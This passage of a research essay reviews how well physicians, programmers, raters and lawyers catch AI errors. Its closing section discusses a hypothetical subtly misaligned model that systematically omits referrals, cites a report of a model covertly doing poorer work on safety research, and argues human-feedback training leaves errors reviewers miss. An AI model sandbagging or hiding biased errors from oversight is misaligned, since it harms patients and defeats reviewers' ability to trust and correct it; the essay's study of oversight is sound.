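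Physicians who left out a suggestion may have skimmed past it or thought it too obvious to write down, rather than rejected it. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Language models had also proposed the possible actions that the experts rated, which may have favoured plans written by AI. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how many of GPT-5.4's bad suggestions the same physicians copied.

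### Errors with nothing to reject

Wu and colleagues also ran the cases through 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors.

When a plan leaves out an urgent test, the physician can't fix it by deleting a suggestion, and the same was true of the drafted reply that missed a child's ketoacidosis. A reviewer who only removed bad suggestions could fix less than a fifth of the severe errors, and would create a new omission each time they removed a good suggestion by mistake.

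The benchmark also tested doing nothing, which carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. By this measure, a physician who rejected the AI's plan without replacing it would do more harm than one who accepted it unread. Real physicians would write their own plan, so the harm from rejecting the AI's plan depends on how good theirs is.

The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated, because many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might handle without being told. But the researchers counted an error as severe only if all three experts gave the action the most extreme rating, so the severe omissions did not just reflect one expert's preference.

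### When a pair does worse than the better partner

Wu's physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems alone. The same pattern appears well beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI did better than people without it by about half a standard deviation. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

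The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and reached similar averages. It also found that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

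Simple arithmetic explains much of this. A reviewer can improve on the AI only in cases where it is wrong, and can spoil its answer in every case where it is right:

$$\text{pair's accuracy} = \text{AI's accuracy} + \text{errors corrected} - \text{right answers spoiled}$$

The invented physician in the first section worked with a system that was right in 90 of 100 cases. The physician corrected 3 of the system's 10 errors but rejected its correct advice in 9 of the other 90 cases, and so was right in 84 cases (90 + 3 − 9). That was 14 more than the physician got right alone, but copying the system would have added 20. If the system were right in 98 cases, a physician who caught both errors but overrode 3% of the correct advice would still be less accurate than the system alone.

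The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows the same thing with real physicians. The language model was right in 88% of decisions, and the physicians were right in 83% after seeing its answers. They would have done better on average by copying every answer.

But copying every answer would also have meant accepting all 92 of the model's errors. The physicians avoided 31 of them but lost 67 correct answers, about two for each error avoided. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does, which average accuracy doesn't measure. A hospital might accept losing two correct answers about mild rashes to catch one missed melanoma.

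Medical Economics was reporting on a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who make a much stronger claim. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who oversee it to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

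The gap between an AI's score alone and a person's score with its help can also overstate how much good advice people reject. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the researchers carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own questions and may have received worse answers. Some of the 16 points between 76% and 92% may therefore reflect good advice that the physicians never saw. Wu's transcripts are better evidence of neglected advice because they record what the model told each physician.

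The pooled evidence on clinicians working with language models is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that scored diagnosis or treatment plans in a comparable way, working with a model raised scores by about 5 points, but the researchers estimated that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI didn't always outperform it.

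### Distrust, or trouble telling good advice from bad?

Emanuel and his co-authors attribute part of the shortfall to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. *RareLens* (2026), a paper on AI for rare diseases, adds that physicians may anchor on their first idea and revise it too little after new information.

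Aversion to AI can't alone explain the results of experiments with wrong advice, because physicians often accept the AI's errors. If they only distrusted AI, they would reject its errors along with its good suggestions. The radiologists in Gaube's study rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality, but followed it just as much.

Trouble telling good advice from bad can explain both mistakes. A physician with only a weak sense of which answers are wrong will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice, however much they trust the model in general. In the dermatology experiment, the same group of physicians, on the same set of questions, gave up just over a third of their right answers when the model was wrong and kept just over a third of their wrong answers when it was right.

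Radiologists can also make both mistakes for a different reason. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the X-ray. This leads a radiologist to dismiss good advice when the two disagree. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both relied on the same image. This makes them too confident when the two agree, because a blurred shadow can cause both to be wrong.

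This means that experts neglect some advice because they generally prefer their own opinion. Those radiologists could have done better by giving the AI more weight in every case, even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes. Clinicians who accept fewer than 1% of drug alerts are probably also rejecting them by default, rather than weighing each one and getting it wrong. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. That looks more like a difference in general willingness than in judgement, though the study included only 19 nurse practitioners.

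Poor discernment also doesn't explain why physicians reject most drug alerts while mammogram readers tend to agree with an AI that has marked nothing. Effort may be part of the reason. Physicians can dismiss an alert with one click, but to follow it they have to rewrite the prescription. Accepting an unmarked mammogram takes no work, whereas a reader who disagrees has to search for a tumour that the software didn't find. In both cases the common mistake is the one that takes less effort, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

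Repeating Wu's trial with some harmful suggestions planted among the good ones could separate physicians' willingness to take advice from their ability to judge it. If the physicians who left out the most good suggestions also copied the fewest harmful ones, the physicians would differ mainly in their willingness to take advice. Any who kept the good suggestions and dropped the harmful ones would be the reviewers a hospital wants, but an override rate alone could not identify them.

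## What happens in everyday clinical work?

Clinics rarely record whether an AI system's advice was wrong or what the clinician would have decided without it, so researchers can seldom measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice or tell whether the advice caused a mistake. If a clinician follows advice to prescribe a needless antibiotic for a sore throat and the patient recovers, nobody has a reason to go back and check the advice.

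Most field studies compare average results with and without a system, which can hide the harm from wrong advice. Studies of electrocardiograms can instead examine individual cases, because the tracing, the computer's interpretation and the physician's note often all survive. Experts can reread the tracing years later and judge which interpretation was correct.

### Misread electrocardiograms

The figure that *Black Box Warning* cites for false readings of atrial fibrillation goes back to a hospital study, *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004). Bogun, Anh and colleagues reread 2,298 electrocardiograms that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the electrocardiogram did not correct the false label.

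Of the 382 patients, 39 received inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and drugs for heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. The false reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation in 43 patients. Physicians caught the error 76% of the time, but when they missed it, the patient received inappropriate treatment about 42% of the time.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covers 988 primary care patients in southern Sweden whose electrocardiograms (ECGs) a computer had labelled with one of these two rhythm disorders. The label was wrong for 89 patients. The physician's own reading was on record for 77 of them, and in 36 of those 77 cases (47%) the physician had accepted the computer's mistake. Twelve patients started blood thinners they didn't need, though none had a major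 bleed on record.

Several of the tracings were hard to read, and Lindow and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians can't be expected to be highly skilled at reading them. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist, who gave the right diagnosis every time. If those nine are among the 41 errors that physicians corrected, the physicians who didn't ask for help corrected only 32 of the other 68.

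Neither study shows how many mistakes the computer caused, because some physicians would have misread the same tracings without it. A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues describe, gives a rough idea. Where the computer was wrong, residents read 57% of tracings correctly without its text and 48% with it, so most of their errors on these tracings would have happened anyway. The share could be different in Sweden, where the physicians and tracings were different.

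Both field studies also started from tracings that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they couldn't count the cases it missed. The Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for years because the software had labelled the rhythm normal. According to the document, such misses are less frequent than false alarms, but nobody has a list of them to check.

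### Mammography before and after modern AI

Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, had looked useful in reading experiments. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without it. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings, compared with 32% without it, but they also recalled 24% of healthy women instead of 17%. The software marked at least one area in 82% of the cancer-free cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer.

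Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared ordinary screening at US centres before and after seven of them adopted computer-aided detection software. The share of healthy women recalled rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by about a fifth, while the cancer detection rate hardly changed. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, noted the debate over how well such systems worked in practice, but still expected them to become more important.

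Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 600,000 American mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms whether or not they used computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was lower with it. They may have searched unmarked tissue less carefully when they used the software, but other differences between the places where they worked with and without it could also explain the result.

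Recent results are much better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the results.

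The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work.

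The trial also counted interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents it as a reduction. The trial's better supported result is that having fewer readers didn't noticeably increase the number of missed cancers.

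None of these headline results separates out the women the AI was wrong about. Interval cancers come closest, because they include tumours that the AI scored low and the radiologist missed. But they also include tumours that nobody could have seen at screening, and the total doesn't show which ones a radiologist without AI would have found. The AI could have caused some radiologists to miss cancers while helping them find more cancers in other women, as it did in the laboratory.

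The effect of an AI error also depends on how a screening programme uses the AI. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes Hungarian clinics where two radiologists read each mammogram before the AI flagged some cases for another human review. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. When the AI missed a tumour, the error couldn't influence the first two readers, who had already made their decisions. In MASAI, by contrast, a wrongly low AI score meant only one radiologist examined the mammogram.

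### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda gives these officers AI Consult, which sends the patient's notes to GPT-4o and returns comments. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would normally have sent the child home, but AI Consult prompted her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

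The first version of AI Consult, introduced in 2024, worked only when the clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used it. The reviewers saw the notes from before and after the advice, so this is one of the few field studies that can show whether clinicians' final decisions followed wrong advice from a language model.

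Some of the model's mistakes came from unfamiliar local shorthand and conditions. It expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) to "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. The clinicians seemed to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. The catch rate was therefore 42%, or 78% if partial adoption counts as catching the error. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

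Clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, while the advice helped make 22% of risky initial plans safer. Agweyu and colleagues conclude from these figures that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the second figure doesn't measure how often clinicians acted on helpful advice. When the researchers audited the 37 recommendations that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

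Clinicians counted as adopting the AI's endorsement of a mistake if they left their notes alone, but they had to change the notes to benefit from a correction. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of consultations, so inertia could explain much of the gap between how often they adopted endorsements and corrections. Even a clinician who never read the advice would appear to accept the endorsements and reject the corrections. Some wrong advice did change care, though, and in one published example it led to an inappropriate antibiotic prescription.

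### Warnings that clinicians had to acknowledge

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks the notes automatically. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can keep the original plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly assigned the tool to about half of the clinicians.

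Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error, so the absolute rates are uncertain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

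The clinicians had to be persuaded to use the warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check still produced a red alert. The software also checked the notes of clinicians without the tool but hid the results, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

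The hidden alerts show what clinicians do without advice, a comparison that most field studies lack. But a lower rate is an improvement only when the alerts are right. A clinician who gives in to a mistaken alert also lowers the rate, and may rise in the rankings as a result. The physicians who rated the visits found treatment errors in 68% of those left in red, which suggests that up to a third of these alerts were false alarms. They also found errors in 34% of the treatments the software marked green. Korom and colleagues don't report whether clinicians checked less carefully after seeing a green tick.

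Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Among patients who answered a follow-up call about a week after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda's safety reports included no case where the AI's advice had created a new danger. They did include the death of an infant after the software had issued several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. The clinician may not have seen them, because the alerts did not display reliably at that stage.

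*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the 16 clinics. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
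|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (uncertainty range 45% lower to 8% higher). Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The clinics had also offered the first version of AI Consult in 2024, and if clinicians in the comparison group had learned from it, that would have narrowed the difference.

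The trial again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, which means they followed at least 723 sound alerts only partly or not at all. These totals combine good and bad alerts, so they don't show how often clinicians caught the bad ones. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, and in most of those cases clinicians had probably ignored a good alert or followed it only partly.

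### Does working with AI erode skill?

AHRQ uses "deskilling" to mean the loss of ability that may follow long reliance on AI, as when a radiologist gradually gets worse at reading images without it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. Physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

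If loss of skill explains the whole drop, then within three months experienced physicians became about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma. There are several reasons to doubt that explanation. The study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also became much busier. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the physicians may have been more tired or hurried.

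In the second period, physicians using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. A change in patients or workload could explain why both figures were lower, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for, so the comparison can't identify the cause. The physicians also knew when the AI was off. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to its help, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a real loss of ability.

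In Kenya, clinicians seemed to improve while using AI. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may partly have learned to write notes that satisfied the software, and nobody tested them with the software switched off. Still, AI Consult comments on work the clinician has already done, while the colonoscopy system points to polyps during the search. Clinicians probably get more practice when they have to produce a plan before seeing criticism than when they wait for the software to highlight a polyp.

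A fair test of whether using AI erodes physicians' skill would randomly assign them to work with or without it for a year, then give both groups the same cases to handle without AI. The difference in their performance would show how much using AI had changed their skill.

### Which laboratory findings hold up?

The field studies confirm that clinicians leave many of a system's errors uncorrected, though the share varies widely. Lindow's team cites the Korean hospital study in the table, which is by Hwan Bae and colleagues.

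| Field study | Who checked the advice | Share of wrong advice caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hwan Bae's study: electrocardiograms | Hospital physicians | 85% |
| Bogun and colleagues: electrocardiograms | Hospital physicians | 76% |
| Lindow and colleagues: electrocardiograms | Primary care physicians | 53% |
| Agweyu and colleagues: first version of AI Consult | Clinical officers | 42%, or 78% counting partial adoption |

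In most of the planted-error studies, participants caught at most half of the wrong advice. The contrast with everyday work is sharpest for electrocardiograms. In an experiment by Hillson and colleagues, also described by Lindow and colleagues, physicians read tracings for simulated patients. Two tracings came with a false rhythm reading, which 24% of the physicians corrected in one case and 10% in the other. A physician in a clinic can feel the patient's pulse, look up an earlier tracing or ask a colleague, and knows that a mistake could harm a real patient. But Hillson's two tracings may also have been unusually misleading, so real stakes may not explain the whole difference.

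The higher catch rates in hospitals fit the idea that skill at the task protects people from wrong advice, but they don't prove it, because the hospitals used different software and saw different patients. Clinicians also neglected good advice, as people did in the laboratory, both in Kenya and when overriding drug alerts. The field studies can't show how much harm the advice itself does, or whether clinicians overlook errors more often when errors are rare.

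Clinics have safeguards that a lone participant in an experiment lacks. In Sweden, physicians accepted 36 of 77 false readings, but only 12 patients started blood thinners. Five later received the right diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional service that supervises such treatment. The other seven took the drug with no correction on record. Judging by the physicians' 53% catch rate alone would therefore overstate the risk that a wrong reading leads to lasting wrong treatment.

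These later checks work best for errors that lead someone to act. In Sweden, every patient who starts blood thinners is referred to the supervising service, which gives another professional a chance to question the diagnosis. If the computer misreads atrial fibrillation as normal and the physician agrees, the patient gets no prescription and no referral, and the disease may go undetected until the patient has a stroke.

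## Do experts outside medicine catch more?

The few studies with known errors give little sign that experts outside medicine catch far more of an AI's mistakes than physicians do. Programmers fixed 39% of hidden errors and people with teaching experience flagged 44%, while catch rates in the medical experiments ran from 22% to 64%. Medicine may still be an unusually hard field for catching mistakes, because a physician can't treat the same patient twice to compare diagnoses and may never learn which was right. If physicians miss errors mainly because medical evidence is so uncertain, programmers and lawyers should catch far more, since they can run the code or look up the case.

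### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two more, it contained an error that made the study's automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. On the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

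They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result. In 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. The example supplied with the task didn't reveal this. Someone who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error in seconds, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows what happened in the 43 tasks where participants left a defect in place.

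| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Most failures happened because participants used checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants much less often noticed a defect and left it in. They recognised 30 defects through targeted checks and fixed 26 of them.

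The success rate rose with skill, from 17% among six self-described beginners to 39% among 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among seven advanced ones. The last figure amounts to about 8 of 14 defects, so the true rate for advanced programmers could be much higher or lower. The study recruited people with basic Python skills and few were experts, so it is better evidence that skill matters than of how well professionals do. Experience with AI agents didn't predict success, just as previous use of AI tools didn't predict which radiologists benefited from AI.

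Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%), but only six people contributed to that figure. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen to 39%, the rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure. Chance, or a few weaker programmers, probably explains part of the gap.

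The improvement between the two halves of the session was larger. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. They then learned which of their solutions had worked, and afterwards they fixed 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice could also explain the improvement, since nobody did the second half without the feedback.

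### Scores for teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied judgements that no test can settle, such as whether a lesson is well paced. Twelve raters with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They kept only the 26 planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, which were probably easier to catch than many natural mistakes.

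The raters flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a discernment index (*d′*) of about 1.1, close to the 1.0 of the invented physician in the first section. They caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Raters often disagreed in their own first scores, so a two-point error could easily look like a difference of opinion.

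The raters knew about teaching, but not always about the subject being taught. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted it when they worked alone, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it.

Raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But each rater had already given a score, so keeping it was usually the right response to a bad output. Even raters who missed an error usually kept their own score, so the error did little damage.

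The programmers were in the opposite position, because the agent's code stayed in the file unless they changed it. When a reviewer notices an AI's error but does nothing, the error ends up in the final work only if the AI's answer is the default.

### Checkpoints in social science

The strongest evidence for expert review comes from *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026). In this study, AI agents carried out 200 research projects on population and health data, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In half of the projects, the agents worked without interruption, and 72% of these had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the results didn't support. In the other half, a researcher had to approve the question, then the method, and finally publication, and 16% had a critical failure.

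The projects with checkpoints also used fixed code to prepare the data and run the statistics, whereas in the others the AI wrote that code itself. Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences in 80 more projects, 20 for each combination.

| Share with a critical failure | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

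Overall, 13 of the 40 projects with checkpoints failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Grouped by fixed code instead, 11 of the 40 projects with it failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without it, which chance would not readily explain. The evidence is therefore stronger for fixed code than for checkpoints, the human attention referred to in the paper's title.

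The definition of failure also makes the checkpoints look more effective. Zhu and colleagues counted a project as a success if the researcher found a flaw and refused to approve publication, so a researcher who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. Independent reviewers judged that 35% of the projects with checkpoints lacked a credible basis for their causal claims, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 of the 100 projects with an unsound design therefore counted as successes, presumably because the researcher had stopped them.

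The projects also seem to have been better with the checkpoints and fixed code. With them, 65% of projects had a credible basis for causal claims, compared with 31% without them. But the experiment doesn't give a catch rate, because Zhu and colleagues planted no errors and didn't report how many flawed projects reached the researcher or how many sound ones the researcher rejected.

One of their examples suggests why the checkpoints may have worked. The AI compared rural and urban residents before and after a rural health insurance scheme began, to test whether the scheme had reduced inflammation. This comparison is valid only if the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand, and a standard test in the fixed code showed that they had not. The AI's early drafts understated the problem, but the researcher had the failed test to go on and declined to publish. The programmers had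 no such warning of their silent defects.

### Invented quotations in court

Lawyers can check a quotation from a court decision against the published text. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with a 30-year career, for a brief he had drafted with AI. The opposing party found the errors, which included several made-up quotations and rulings attributed to real decisions and a citation to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

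Renfer admitted he hadn't verified the quotations. He said he had panicked after accidentally saving over an earlier draft, but the court didn't believe him, partly because he had filed the brief a week before it was due. The court also noted that his legal arguments were valid. A reader who knew the law would have agreed with them and had little reason to look up the quotations.

Renfer skipped the check, but lawyers who do check can also miss errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI errors in a motion. According to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm's citation review missed the errors and opposing lawyers found them. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) describes another case, in which a retired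 judge found a brief so persuasive that he almost put its invented citations into an order.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Many involve people without a lawyer, but lawyers were responsible for about 40% of the 1,058 American cases listed by June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These counts can't show how often lawyers catch AI errors, because they leave out the errors that lawyers corrected before filing and those that nobody has noticed.

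In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real decision for something it doesn't support. A lawyer can catch an invented case with a simple search, but has to read a real case to discover that it has been misdescribed. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also said that misleading summaries and interpretations are harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

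### What makes an error easy to catch?

The kind of error seems to matter more than the profession. In the programming study, the same participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% of those in the hardest task, although they had the same tools and could run the code in both.

A test that takes little effort is worth running even when errors are rare. But a reviewer has to choose a test that would expose the error. One programmer told Dissanayake's team that when the tests and required checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". The checks had never covered the requirement that the agent's code broke.

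An independent source can answer a question that the reviewer can't, as the cardiologist did for the Swedish physicians who asked about false electrocardiogram readings. Asking the agent to check its own code is much less reliable, because it may overlook the same requirement again for the same reason. Even a good source helps only if the reviewer consults it. Renfer could have looked up his quotations, and Lyell's students could have looked up every drug.

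Automatic checks can reveal an error even if the reviewer doesn't suspect one. Programmers in Dissanayake's study couldn't move on until the required checks passed, so they had to deal with any error the checks exposed. This suggests that organisations should automate easy tests where they can. A law firm could have software look up every citation and block the filing if a case doesn't exist, instead of relying on a busy lawyer to do it.

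In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI systems could find errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs. All but the weakest system found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched case names. Misdescribed rulings were harder to find. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 83% of them, but weaker systems found only about half. About six in ten of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained no planted error, so a lawyer using it would have to sort through many false alarms and might start to ignore its warnings, as physicians do with drug alerts.

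Once software has removed the invented cases, more of the errors left for people to find will be real cases that someone has misread. Similarly, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that the errors left in AI-generated research will resemble those that people already miss, because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people.

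## Would expert review catch a subtly misaligned model?

A subtly misaligned model gives answers that look competent but systematically differ from what its users want. Suppose a language model drafts treatment plans for family doctors, and its training rewarded low costs more than its developers intended. Its diagnoses are good and its doses correct, but it omits specialist referrals slightly more often than a careful physician would. Most patients who miss a referral come to no harm, and each plan looks reasonable to the doctor who reads it.

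None of the medical studies tested a subtly misaligned model. They used errors that researchers had inserted or mistakes the software made on its own. Adam's hotline experiment and Jabbour's experiment on respiratory failure came closest, because the researchers deliberately biased the AI's advice. But the biases were large, and each participant judged only eight or nine cases, too few to reveal a slight bias. Outside medicine, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done poorer work on safety research.

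### How its errors would differ

Faulty systems often err in more than one direction. For example, the AI in Taib's mammography study left some cancers unmarked and marked some harmless tissue. A misaligned model's errors go in the same direction, so they add up. If the imagined model leaves out one necessary referral in every 1,000 plans, and doctors use it for ten million plans a year, 10,000 patients a year will miss a referral unless a doctor notices the omission.

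Some of these errors would probably be the kinds that reviewers are worst at catching, even if nobody intended it, because training on people's ratings tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they miss. By contrast, researchers who plant errors often choose ones that an expert should be able to recognise. Physicians' expectations could add to the problem. AHRQ warns that clinicians may examine advice less thoroughly when it supports what they already suspect. A doctor who doubts that a patient needs a specialist is unlikely to question a plan that omits a referral.

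The model's errors may also all be omissions, in which case a doctor who checks every sentence of a plan will find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer can look identical to a complete one.

### Which medical findings carry over?

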